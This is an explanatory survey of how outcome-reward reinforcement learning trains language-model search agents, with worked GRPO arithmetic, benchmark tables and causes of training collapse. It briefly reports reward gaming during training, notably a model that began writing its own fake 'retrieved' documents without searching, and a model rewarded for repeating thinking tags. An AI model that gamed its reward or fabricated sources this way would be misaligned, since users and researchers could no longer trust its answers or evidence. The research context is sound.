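# Training language models with reinforcement learning to search and answer: how outcome rewards shape reliance on retrieved text

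## Answering questions from memory and from retrieved text

A search agent is a language model that can issue search queries, read the results and search again before it answers a question. Since early 2025, researchers have trained many such agents with reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, a scoring rule grades them, and the training algorithm makes the better-graded attempts more likely. The grade is usually an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer matches a reference answer, so a correct answer gets the same reward whether the model remembered it or looked it up. Much of the research on these agents is about how this affects when a model searches, how much its answers depend on what it finds, whether it ever declines to answer, and what happens to the facts it knew before this training.

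### Facts in the weights

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, and as it does, its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts, come to hold many facts. Parametric knowledge is what the model can state from those weights alone. Researchers measure it with closed-book tests, in which the model answers questions without a search tool or a supplied passage.

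How much a model memorises about a subject depends heavily on how much people have written about it. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested ten models on questions about people, places and works, using monthly Wikipedia page views to estimate popularity. Accuracy rose with popularity for almost every type of question. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right, and the far larger GPT-3 (davinci-003) got 19%. They concluded that larger models would memorise more well-known facts but not many more obscure ones.

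Later models have partly overturned that forecast. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and measured storage and recall separately. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that leads up to it, and as known if the model answers four questions about it, in two wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26 to 34% when they answered at once and 11 to 12% when they could reason first. Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-visited fifth, but it recalled only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, against 84.6% of the popular ones.

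Smaller models encode fewer facts. Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, failed to encode 85% of the same facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion. Most controlled studies of search agents use open models of 0.8 to 32 billion parameters, so the models they study lack many facts and fail to recall some of those they have encoded.

Models' knowledge of recent facts is patchy because their training data stops at a cutoff date. *TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on more than 23,000 questions about dated news events. Accuracy stayed roughly level for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped for 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' cutoffs. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested current models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which absorbed some local units into others. For one group of absorbed units, 12 of 16 models gave only the outdated answer 89 to 100%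 of the time when the prompt included no date. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, since a model that gives the old answer by default can give the new one when the question names the reform.

### Retrieve, then read

Supplying the model with text is the usual remedy for invented answers about recent events, as *LLMLagBench* (2025) notes, and it is also used for rare facts. In standard retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches once using the user's question, places the retrieved passages in the model's context, and asks the model for one answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this design cannot refine the query and that irrelevant passages can mislead the model.

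Retrieved text can also make a model's answers worse. When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the top paragraph from a neural retriever, 17% of the questions in their set went from wrong to right, and 10% went from right to wrong. The paragraph contained the answer for 88% of the questions that retrieval corrected, but for only 14% of those it made wrong. Most of the harm was to questions about popular subjects, which the model already remembered well. The researchers then retrieved text only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold, which brought the best accuracy to 46.5%, 5.3 points above any setup without such a rule.

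A single search fails on multi-hop questions, which link two or more facts, for another reason. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an early method for training search agents, reproduces one such question: "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and ..." If a program searches once, using the question as its query, the most useful passage it can get is the article on the perfume, which names Britney Spears but does not give her birthplace. Fetching more passages for the same query helps little, because nothing in the question distinguishes Spears's biography from those of thousands of other singers. The program has to get her name from the perfume article before it can search for her birthplace.

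To find the birthplace of the singer behind the Curious fragrance, the trained agent first searched for the fragrance and read that the singer was Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and found that it was McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third search, on where McComb is, although it already had the answer. A comparison model trained with reinforcement learning but without a search tool guessed that the singer was Beyoncé and answered Houston.

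### Scoring an answer

Most papers in this area score answers by comparing strings. Exact match (EM) is 1 if the answer equals a reference answer after both have lost their capital letters, punctuation and articles, and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let P be the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer. Then

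F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the reference is "McComb, Mississippi" and a model answers "Britney Spears comes from McComb, Mississippi", the answer is true, but EM is 0 because the strings differ. Two of the answer's six words occur in the reference, so P = 1/3. Both reference words occur in the answer, so R = 1 and F1 = 0.5. The false answer "Jackson, Mississippi" also gets an EM of 0 and an F1 of 0.5, since P and R are both 1/2. Neither score measures truth directly, which matters more when a score is used as a training reward.

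Some papers, including those by Mallen et al. and Gu et al., use a looser rule that accepts any output containing the reference. Under this rule, the sentence about Spears scores 1. Their accuracies are therefore not comparable with strict EM scores.

### The common test bed

Jin and colleagues tested their agents in a setting common in the literature. The search tool covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and returns three passages per search. It uses a dense retriever (E5 in their case), a neural network that turns the query and every passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the query's. It can match a passage phrased quite differently from the query, unlike older systems that rank by shared words.

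A frozen corpus makes experiments inexpensive and repeatable, but the one used here contains nothing newer than 2018. The models being tested were developed years later and were very likely trained on much of the same encyclopedia, so the setting is a poor test of whether a model can find out something new.

Seven question sets go with it, three of them mostly single-fact:

- Natural Questions (NQ) consists of real queries to Google search with short answers.
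- TriviaQA, by the description in *OptiSet* (2026), pairs trivia questions with answers, both from online sources.
- PopQA is the set that Mallen and colleagues built: 14,000 questions generated from templates over Wikidata, a public database of facts, with deliberate coverage of obscure subjects.

The other four are multi-hop:

- HotpotQA has about 113,000 questions, which crowd workers wrote from the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026).
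- 2WikiMultiHopQA has 192,606 questions of four types, by the count in *ConRAG* (2026). Some require an inference, such as that a father's father is a grandfather.
- MuSiQue chains single-hop questions into sequences of two to four hops. Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, joined two questions only where the answer to one was a named entity that the next one mentioned. An example is "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?"
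- Bamboogle has just 125 handwritten two-hop questions, which its makers designed, as *ARBOR* (2026) explains, to be hard for a search engine to answer directly.

Questions labelled multi-hop may not need more than one hop, especially those in HotpotQA. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) classified 100 of the dataset's questions by hand in *HotpotQA* and found that 42% required the reader to identify a linking entity before the rest of the question made sense. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019) reports that only 27% of questions built around such an entity needed more than one hop when the reader had a short list of candidate paragraphs. Often the reader could take a shortcut because only one paragraph on the list mentioned the type of thing the question asked for. Searching all of Wikipedia removes some of these shortcuts but probably not all.

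The table gives exact-match scores that Jin and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, before any reinforcement learning.

| Dataset | Type | No search | One retrieval step |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | general | 0.134 | 0.349 |
| TriviaQA | general | 0.408 | 0.585 |
| PopQA | general | 0.140 | 0.392 |
| HotpotQA | multi-hop | 0.183 | 0.299 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | multi-hop | 0.250 | 0.235 |
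| MuSiQue | multi-hop | 0.031 | 0.058 |
| Bamboogle | multi-hop | 0.120 | 0.208 |

A single retrieval step adds 18 to 25 points on the general sets, nearly 12 on HotpotQA, and fewer than three on MuSiQue, but slightly lowers the score on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The HotpotQA gain fits the suspicion that many of its questions need only one good passage. The Bamboogle gain amounts to eleven questions. Bamboogle also depends less on search than its design suggests. The 14-billion-parameter version of the same model scored 0.432 on it by reasoning step by step from memory, and 0.192 with one retrieval step.

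### Closed book against open book

The scores in the table depend on both whether the retriever found the right passage and whether the model used it. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026), in *NanoKnow*, removed the retriever from the comparison. They worked with nanochat, a family of small models whose entire pretraining corpus is public, and searched that corpus for documents that answer each question. They found at least one for 66.2% of NQ questions. They then asked the models those questions closed-book and open-book, with a 200-word extract around the answer in the open-book prompt.

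Models with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered just under 20% of the NQ questions closed-book and 47 to 52% when given an extract containing the answer. Models with 2.2 billion parameters answered 24 to 25% closed-book and 48 to 50% with the extract. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, answered fewer than 3% either way. Even the better models missed about half the questions when the extract contained the answer, and a search tool cannot fix those errors.

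In the two larger sizes, closed-book accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that appeared in more than fifty training documents as for answers that appeared in one to five. Supplying the extract narrowed this gap but did not close it. Memory also helped on SQuAD, a reading test in which the passage always contains the answer. One 1.9-billion-parameter model scored 0.672 on questions whose answers had occurred in its training data and 0.554 on the others. Questions on well-covered subjects may be easier to read about, but the gap is large enough that an open-book score should not be treated as a measure of reading alone. Irrelevant text reduced accuracy on NQ, as judged by another language model. In one arrangement of the prompt, adding one unrelated passage to the relevant one cut accuracy from 0.492 to 0.447, and adding four cut it to 0.378.

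The advantage of retrieval shrinks as models grow. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, one retrieval step raised Qwen2.5's score on NQ by 24 points at 3 billion parameters, 21 or 22 points at 7 billion and 13 points at 14 billion. The gain shrank because closed-book scores rose with model size while scores with retrieval hardly changed.

### Teaching models to search before 2025

Researchers had been teaching models to search for years by other means. The simplest was prompting, in which a person writes instructions that lead the model through rounds of searching, drafting and checking. Other methods trained models to imitate examples. Toolformer learned from text with tool calls inserted in it, and Self-RAG from examples with special markers that showed when to retrieve and whether a passage supported the answer. OpenAI's *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) added human preferences.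 The researchers first trained GPT-3 to copy about 6,000 human browsing sessions, then collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a second model to predict which answer people would prefer. Their best system wrote 64 answers and kept the one with the highest predicted preference. People preferred its answers to the human demonstrators' own 56% of the time. Reinforcement learning against the same predictor helped less than picking the best of 64.

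Prompting and WebGPT depended on people to write the workflow, record the sessions or judge the answers. Toolformer did not, since it labelled its own training text, but it still learned by imitation. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model trained by imitation copies one way of breaking up a question and gets little practice at recovering from a failed search. Training with an outcome reward needs only a question, a reference answer and a scorer such as EM or F1. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, had suggested that rewards for final answers alone could produce elaborate reasoning, and Search-R1 applied the same approach to search within weeks.

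Li and colleagues add the condition that training questions should be hard to answer from memory. Jin and colleagues drew their training questions from NQ and HotpotQA. Without searching, Qwen2.5-7B already scores 13% on held-out NQ questions and 18% on held-out HotpotQA questions. When the model can answer a question from memory, it gets the reward whether or not it searches.

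## How GRPO trains a model to search

Each step of Search-R1's training is one round of attempts, scores and weight updates, and a full run has about 500 steps. The updates can use either Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an established method from 2017, or Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. Jin and colleagues used PPO by default and for their main results. GRPO is simpler and widely used for search agents, and its arithmetic explains a good deal about how a reward changes a model's behavior.

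### From question to reward

The step starts with a prompt containing a few instructions followed by the question. The model must reason between thinking tags each time it gets new information. If it lacks some knowledge, it may write a query between search tags, and it may do this any number of times. When it needs no more information, it writes a short answer between answer tags. To see which habits training would produce by itself, Jin and colleagues left out any advice to search, reflect or break the question into parts.

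The model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time until it closes a search tag or an answer tag, or ends its text. The program that runs the rollout then does one of three things:

- If the model has written a query, the program pauses it, sends the query to the retriever, and adds the top three passages to the text between tags that mark them as retrieved information. The model then carries on writing from the longer text.
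- If the model has written an answer, the rollout ends.
- If it has written neither, the program adds a fixed sentence in the model's own voice, "My action is not correct. Let me rethink.", and lets it continue.

Each of these counts as an action, and the limit is four. In the procedure the paper describes, the answer also counts, so a rollout that ends in an answer can contain at most three searches. The rollout about the Curious fragrance reached the limit with three searches and an answer. If the model has not answered after four actions, it can no longer do so.

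The program then computes EM between the text inside the answer tags and the reference answer, and the result, 1 or 0, is the whole reward. A rollout gets no reward for a well-chosen query, for finding the right passage, or for keeping to the format. Jin and colleagues left out a format reward because their trained model already used the tags reliably.

### The GRPO objective

Training should reinforce a correct answer more when the model usually fails the question than when it nearly always gets it right. Both answers earn the same reward, so training algorithms compare each reward with a baseline, and the difference is called the advantage. In PPO, the baseline comes from a critic, a second model that learns to predict the reward from the text so far. *DeepSeekMath* gives two reasons for dropping the critic. It is typically about as large as the model being trained, which takes extra memory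 and computation, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token brings a reward. GRPO instead has the model attempt the same question several times and uses the average reward of those attempts as the baseline.

With the search tool added, GRPO adjusts the weights to increase the following quantity, averaged over questions:

J(θ) = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Mᵢ) Σₜ mᵢₜ [ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ ) − βKᵢₜ ]

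The symbols have these meanings:

- θ stands for the model's weights.
- G is the number of rollouts per question, five in Search-R1. The index i runs over the rollouts and t over the tokens in each.
- mᵢₜ is the mask. It is 1 if the model wrote token t of rollout i, and 0 if the search tool supplied it. Mᵢ is the number of tokens in rollout i that the model wrote.
- ρᵢₜ is a ratio of two probabilities for the same token, given the question and all the text before it, including any passages. The numerator is the probability under the current weights, and the denominator is the probability under the weights that produced the rollout.
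- Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i. Every token in the rollout shares it.
- ε limits how far a single batch can move the model. The clip function replaces ρᵢₜ with 1 − ε if it is below that value and with 1 + ε if it is above. Search-R1 sets ε to 0.2.
- Kᵢₜ estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference copy of itself. If u is the token's probability under the reference copy divided by its probability under the current weights, then Kᵢₜ = u − ln u − 1, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise.
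- β sets the weight of that penalty. Search-R1 uses 0.001, while *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

Clipping removes the benefit of changing a token's probability beyond a set limit. Suppose a token has an advantage of +2 and its probability has risen by 30%. Then ρ is 1.3, so the first term in the minimum is 2.6 and the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4. The minimum stays at 2.4 however much further the probability rises, so raising it no longer increases the objective. With a negative advantage, lowering the probability stops increasing the objective once it has fallen by 20%. If an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum is the unclipped term, so the algorithm can still correct the mistake.

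The KL penalty keeps the model's language close to that of the starting model. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) set this penalty to zero when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, and found that the model sometimes wrote nonsense late in training.

### Five attempts at one question

The advantage is the reward, less the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

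Here rᵢ is the reward of rollout i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose that the model makes five attempts at the fragrance question, whose reference answer is "McComb, Mississippi":

1. It searches for the fragrance, then for Britney Spears's birthplace, and answers "McComb, Mississippi". The reward is 1.
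2. It makes the same two searches and answers "McComb". The strings differ, so the reward is 0.
3. It searches for the fragrance, sees Louisiana magnolia in the list of scents, and answers "Louisiana". The reward is 0.
4. It answers "Houston" without searching. The reward is 0.
5. It uses all four actions without giving an answer. The reward is 0.

The mean is 0.2. The standard deviation is the square root of (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²)/5, which is 0.4. The first rollout therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.2)/0.4 = +2, and each of the others has (0 − 0.2)/0.4 = −0.5. These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by five. Some software uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by four and gives advantages of +1.79 and −0.45. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.

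The update raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the first rollout, including any that did not help. It lowers the probability of every token the model wrote in the second, even though that rollout had the same searches and a nearly correct answer. The algorithm can separate good steps from bad ones only by averaging over many rollouts, because good steps appear more often in successful ones. If the model had guessed "McComb, Mississippi" from memory in the fourth rollout, that rollout would have received the same advantage as the first.

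With rewards of 1 and 0, the advantages depend only on how many of the five attempts succeed:

| Correct rollouts out of five | Advantage of a correct rollout | Advantage of a wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 | 0 | none |

When all five rewards are equal, each equals the mean and every advantage is zero. Only the KL term is left, so the model learns nothing from a question it gets right on all five attempts or wrong on all five. Group size therefore matters for hard questions. If the model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly, five attempts include at least one success only 23% of the time, while 64 attempts, the number in *DeepSeekMath*, include one 96% of the time. Song and colleagues used 16 attempts and sorted their training questions by how many attempts an untrained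 model needed to answer each one correctly. Including questions that took more than 20 attempts raised average accuracy on three multi-hop sets from 58.8% to 60.8%, under a loose rule that accepts any output containing the reference answer.

### Why the scale of the reward cancels out

Dividing by the standard deviation has a consequence that matters whenever a reward has more than one part. Suppose that every reward r in a group becomes ar + b, where a is positive. The mean becomes aμ + b and the standard deviation becomes aσ. Leaving out the tiny δ, the advantage is then

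(ar + b − aμ − b) / (aσ) = (r − μ) / σ

which is what it was before. Paying 10 for a correct answer instead of 1 changes nothing, and neither does paying −1 for a wrong answer instead of 0. A penalty that falls on all five rollouts equally has no effect at all.

Dividing by the standard deviation can make small differences in reward large. If the five rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.99, the mean is 0.998 and the standard deviation is 0.004. The last rollout has an advantage of −2, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer in the group. So a penalty of 0.01 for unwanted behaviour has little influence when the group contains both right and wrong answers, but determines the advantages when all the answers are right. The constant δ reduces this effect only when the differences are about as small as δ.

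*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, notes that questions whose answers vary little in correctness produce larger advantages, such as the +2 and −2 in the table. The cancellation comes from normalising within each question's group. PPO has no such group, so a reward that works under one algorithm may behave differently under the other.

### Leaving retrieved text out of the loss

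Retrieved-token masking removes the tokens returned by the retriever from the objective and from the KL term. It is needed because the model did not write those tokens, a problem that ordinary language-model training does not have. Without the mask, the update for a successful rollout would raise the probability that the model itself writes the retrieved Wikipedia passages, and the update for a failed rollout would lower it. Neither change has anything to do with searching or answering well.

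The passages still affect training because they remain in the context. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* that masked text influences the tokens that follow it. When the first rollout in the example succeeds, the update raises the probability of writing "McComb" after a passage that says Spears was born there. The model learns to use retrieved text only through such changes to the probability of what it writes next.

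Jin and colleagues tested the mask by training with and without it, using PPO. For Qwen2.5-7B, average EM over the seven question sets was 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without, and the mask helped on every set. For the 3-billion-parameter model the averages were 0.303 and 0.262, although the unmasked version did very slightly better on MuSiQue and Bamboogle. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains agents against a simulated search engine, repeated the comparison with LLaMA-3.2-3B and found a smaller gap, 36.07% against 34.53%. The method works even without the mask, since the unmasked 7B model still beat a single retrieval step, which scored 0.304.

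### What Search-R1 gained over a single retrieval

Search-R1 mainly compares its method with standard RAG on the untrained model. The table shows EM for both, with Search-R1 trained by PPO from the base model. A base model has learned only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model has also learned to follow requests.

| Dataset | 3B, RAG | 3B, Search-R1 | 7B, RAG | 7B, Search-R1 | 14B, RAG | 14B, Search-R1 |
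|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 0.348 | 0.406 | 0.349 | 0.480 | 0.327 | 0.486 |
| TriviaQA | 0.544 | 0.587 | 0.585 | 0.638 | 0.585 | 0.676 |
| PopQA | 0.387 | 0.435 | 0.392 | 0.457 | 0.376 | 0.480 |
| HotpotQA | 0.255 | 0.284 | 0.299 | 0.433 | 0.279 | 0.468 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.226 | 0.273 | 0.235 | 0.382 | 0.160 | 0.470 |
| MuSiQue | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.058 | 0.196 | 0.051 | 0.241 |
| Bamboogle | 0.080 | 0.088 | 0.208 | 0.432 | 0.192 | 0.528 |
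| Average | 0.270 | 0.303 | 0.304 | 0.431 | 0.281 | 0.479 |

The two larger models gained most on multi-hop questions. The 3B base model gained almost nothing on MuSiQue and answered one more question correctly on Bamboogle. The paper's headline improvements of 41% at 7B and 20% at 3B are relative, and each is for the starting model that did better at that size. That was the base model at 7B and, at 3B, the instruction-tuned model, which averaged 0.325.

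Neither repeated searching nor training produced these gains alone. IRCoT and Search-o1, which prompt the untrained 7B model to search repeatedly, averaged 0.239 and 0.206, both worse than RAG, which retrieves once. Training without a search tool raised the 7B model to 0.276, also below RAG. The 7B model trained with search averaged 0.375 with one passage per search, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. Jin and colleagues suggest that one passage too often misses the answer and that five bring in distracting text.

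RAG used an untrained model, whereas Search-R1 could learn during training what kind of short answer earns an exact match, so some of its gain could come from better formatting. *ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluates a similar agent on exact match and also has another language model judge whether each answer is correct in substance. Its 7B agent, trained from the base model, beat RAG on MuSiQue by 15 points on exact match and 19 points on the judge's verdict, and on HotpotQA by 9 and 11 points. The advantage did not shrink when the wording of the answer mattered less, so formatting cannot explain most of it.

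The size of the Search-R1 result is less certain than its direction. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the 7B PPO run with the same data, retriever and prompt. They got an average of 0.403, nearly three points below the original, and report that others have also failed to match the original score. Because two runs of the same recipe can differ this much, small differences between algorithms may not be meaningful.

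### PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE compared

Jin and colleagues also trained each model with GRPO. It learned faster than PPO, whose critic needs some steps before its predictions are useful, but its reward collapsed after many steps while PPO's stayed stable. Neither algorithm had consistently higher final scores. GRPO was ahead by about a point for both 3B models and the 7B instruction-tuned model, while PPO was ahead by eight points for the 7B base model, 0.431 to 0.350. The follow-up by Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, added 14B models. PPO led by 1.7 points for the base model and GRPO by 1.3 for the instruction-tuned one. Adding a small reward for correct format raised GRPO's score on the 7B base model to 0.420, closing most of the gap with PPO. *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted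 Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) later compared the two algorithms after 200 training steps and found nearly equal scores, with PPO at 21.06% and GRPO at 21.00% in one pair of runs, and 30.19% and 29.88% in another.

Xu and colleagues also tested REINFORCE, a 1992 algorithm that multiplies each token's update by the rollout's reward, usually minus a baseline. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE, using an EM reward and a shorter prompt that does not ask for reasoning before each search. They reported average scores of 0.422 for PPO with 1.97 searches per question, 0.433 for GRPO with 1.44, and 0.437 for REINFORCE with 1.35.

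| Algorithm | Average EM, as published | Average EM over the seven sets | Searches, single-hop sets | Searches, multi-hop sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.422 | 0.422 | 1.96 | 1.98 |
| GRPO | 0.433 | 0.422 | 1.03 | 1.84 |
| REINFORCE | 0.437 | 0.425 | 1.02 | 1.68 |

PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE have practically identical accuracy when their scores are averaged the same way, as in the third column. In the published ranking, PPO's figure is the mean of its scores on the seven question sets, while the figures for GRPO and REINFORCE match the mean of the single-hop average and the multi-hop average, which gives the easier single-hop sets more weight. At 3B the paper does show a real gap, with REINFORCE at 0.328, PPO at 0.297 and GRPO in between.

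The difference in search frequency is large whichever average is used. The PPO-trained model searched about twice per question, whether the question needed one fact or several. The models trained with GRPO and REINFORCE searched about once for single-hop questions and nearly twice for multi-hop ones, and answered equally well. Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO's critic, which must predict a single final reward from long texts, fails to identify redundant searches as useless. The 3B models searched exactly once per question under all three algorithms, so the difference disappeared at that size. Searching only once may also explain why the 3B base model in Search-R1 gained so little on multi-hop questions, though it used a different prompt.

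Xu and colleagues attribute REINFORCE's stability to its lack of a baseline, which in GRPO is a noisy average over a few rollouts. But they report in their appendix that the REINFORCE runs also sampled five rollouts per question to estimate a baseline. If so, the difference in stability must have another cause, perhaps GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Jin and colleagues have more direct evidence that group size matters. With the 7B base model, GRPO averaged 0.350 with groups of five, 0.363 with groups of three and 0.410 with single rollouts, a setting they treat as equivalent to REINFORCE. Taken literally, the formula would give a single rollout an advantage of zero. Models trained with larger groups learned faster but collapsed more easily.

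### Why GRPO runs collapse

Jin and colleagues saved a copy of the model every 100 steps. When a run in the group-size experiment collapsed, they tested the last copy saved before the collapse. A final score for GRPO can therefore come from a model saved partway through training, which hides some of the algorithm's instability.

In the worst published case, Jin, Yoon and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, on the same data as Qwen2.5-7B. It scored 0.344 with PPO but 0.100 with GRPO, and only 0.061 on NQ, while the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B base model reached 0.420 with GRPO. They found that the reasoning model followed instructions poorly and rarely produced a correctly formatted search call early in training, so it had few successes to learn from. With PPO, it slowly learned to search. They attribute GRPO's failure to noisier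 updates. The worked example suggests another contributing factor, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails.

Deng and colleagues studied collapsed training runs of Qwen2.5 models on NQ. They tracked the probability that the model assigned to its own correct rollouts, which should rise during training. It stayed flat at first, fell slowly from about step 60 to step 120 while the reward was still rising, and then fell sharply as the updates became enormous. In a separate test on the 3B model, they applied a single GRPO update to questions with both correct and incorrect rollouts. Late in training, between steps 120 and 140, the update made the correct rollouts less likely for more than half of the questions.

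They attribute this to right and wrong rollouts sharing too much text. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong rollouts began with a search that fetched the same documents as a correct one. Each of those searches receives a negative advantage, like the second rollout in the fragrance example, and lowering its probability also lowers that of the correct rollouts that begin the same way. Retrieved passages make the problem worse because they are unlike the model's own writing and leave it less certain of what it writes next. Deng and colleagues added a penalty that applies only when an update lowers the probability of one of the model's actions, and only to the tokens responsible. Average accuracy rose by 45.2% at 3B and 37.1% at 7B, in relative terms, over plain GRPO.

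Two other papers give different accounts. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) traces the collapse to the ratio ρ, which falls sharply as the current weights move away from those that produced the rollouts. Penalizing that movement for individual tokens gained 10.6 points over the Search-R1 baseline. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) links the collapse to negative advantages that persistently outweigh positive ones, and reports that rebalancing the two makes training more stable. These accounts are largely compatible, since strong negative updates to shared text would lower the probability of good rollouts, and therefore ρ. But a successful remedy does not establish the original cause, and all three remedies restrain the same downward push on probabilities.

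PPO can collapse too. When Xu and colleagues trained with the original Search-R1 prompt, the 7B model began to produce more and more thinking tags, its outputs grew uncontrollably long and its score fell. In one example from late in the run, the model was asked when the first Curious George book came out. It retrieved a passage that gave 1941, then repeated "1941" inside one pair of thinking tags after another without giving an answer. In the 100 steps before the collapse, rollouts with more thinking tags tended to earn higher rewards (a correlation of 0.43, against roughly zero in a stable run), so PPO may have been reinforcing the tags themselves. Removing the instruction to reason before each action made training stable and raised the average score from 0.403 to 0.422.

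### How R1-Searcher and ReSearch differ

Two other agents from March 2025 use the same basic loop, with tags, pauses for retrieval and a mask over the passages, but differ in algorithm, reward and training questions.

| | Search-R1 | R1-Searcher | ReSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | PPO by default, GRPO as an alternative | Reinforce++ | GRPO |
| Reward for the answer | EM | F1, after a first stage that rewards searching | F1, or 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format |
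| Training questions | NQ and HotpotQA | HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
| Rollouts per question | 5 with GRPO | 16 | 5 |
| Models | Qwen2.5, 3B to 14B | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5, 7B and 32B |

Song and colleagues taught the model to search before they rewarded it for correct answers. The first stage used only 350 questions, and a rollout earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct format, whatever its answer. The second stage used 8,148 questions, dropped the reward for searching and rewarded the F1 score of the answer, less 2 points if the format was wrong. A perfect answer in the wrong format therefore scored −1, less than a wrong answer in the correct format. They penalized format errors this heavily because the model had at one point started to write its own "retrieved" documents without sending a query. When they skipped the first stage with Llama-3.1-8B,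 the model stopped searching and answered directly.

The trained Llama model scored 0.648 on HotpotQA by the loose containment rule, against 0.334 for the same model with standard RAG. These scores are not comparable with those of Search-R1, which used strict EM and a different copy of Wikipedia. Song and colleagues also compared Reinforce++, the algorithm they used, with GRPO; neither uses a critic. Their averages were nearly equal, at 58.9% and 59.0%. GRPO led to longer outputs and more searches and did better on Bamboogle, which was not in the training data. Reinforce++ did better on the two datasets used in training.

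ReSearch is the closest of the three to plain GRPO. Chen and colleagues trained on the 19,938 questions in MuSiQue's training set and retrieved five passages per search. A badly answered but well-formatted rollout gets a reward of 0.1, which normalisation can turn into a large advantage early in training. If all five answers to a question are wrong and only one rollout keeps to the format, that rollout has an advantage of +2, the same as a lone correct answer would have. Once some answers are right, the 0.1 matters far less.

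ReSearch, trained from the instruction-tuned 7B model, scored 22.3% EM on MuSiQue, compared with 6.2% for RAG. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scored 47.6%, compared with 25.8% for RAG, although it had not trained on any questions from that dataset. The 32B version scored 26.4% on MuSiQue and 44.9% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. ReSearch's reward kept rising through training and showed no sign of the collapse that Search-R1 had under GRPO, possibly because the runs were short. Two passes through the data at 256 questions per batch take about 156 steps, compared with 500 in Search-R1, and the rapid decline in the runs that Deng and colleagues examined began only around step 120.

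## What an exact-match reward teaches and what it misses

An exact-match (EM) reward trains a model to end with a short answer in the dataset's own wording. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO, its answers over the first 250 steps were about 15% shorter under an EM reward than under a token F1 reward. The EM reward depends on nothing else in the rollout. In the Curious fragrance example, the near miss "McComb", the wild guess "Houston" and a missing answer all get 0, while "McComb, Mississippi" gets 1 whether the model read it in a passage or guessed it.

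Token F1 distinguishes the near miss from the wild guess because "McComb" now gets a reward of 0.67. That rollout's GRPO advantage among the five in the example rises from −0.5 with EM to +0.79 with F1, so the update reinforces its searches. But F1 also rewards some false answers. "Jackson, Mississippi" gets 0.5, and if the other four rollouts in its group get 0, its advantage is +2, the same as for a lone correct answer.

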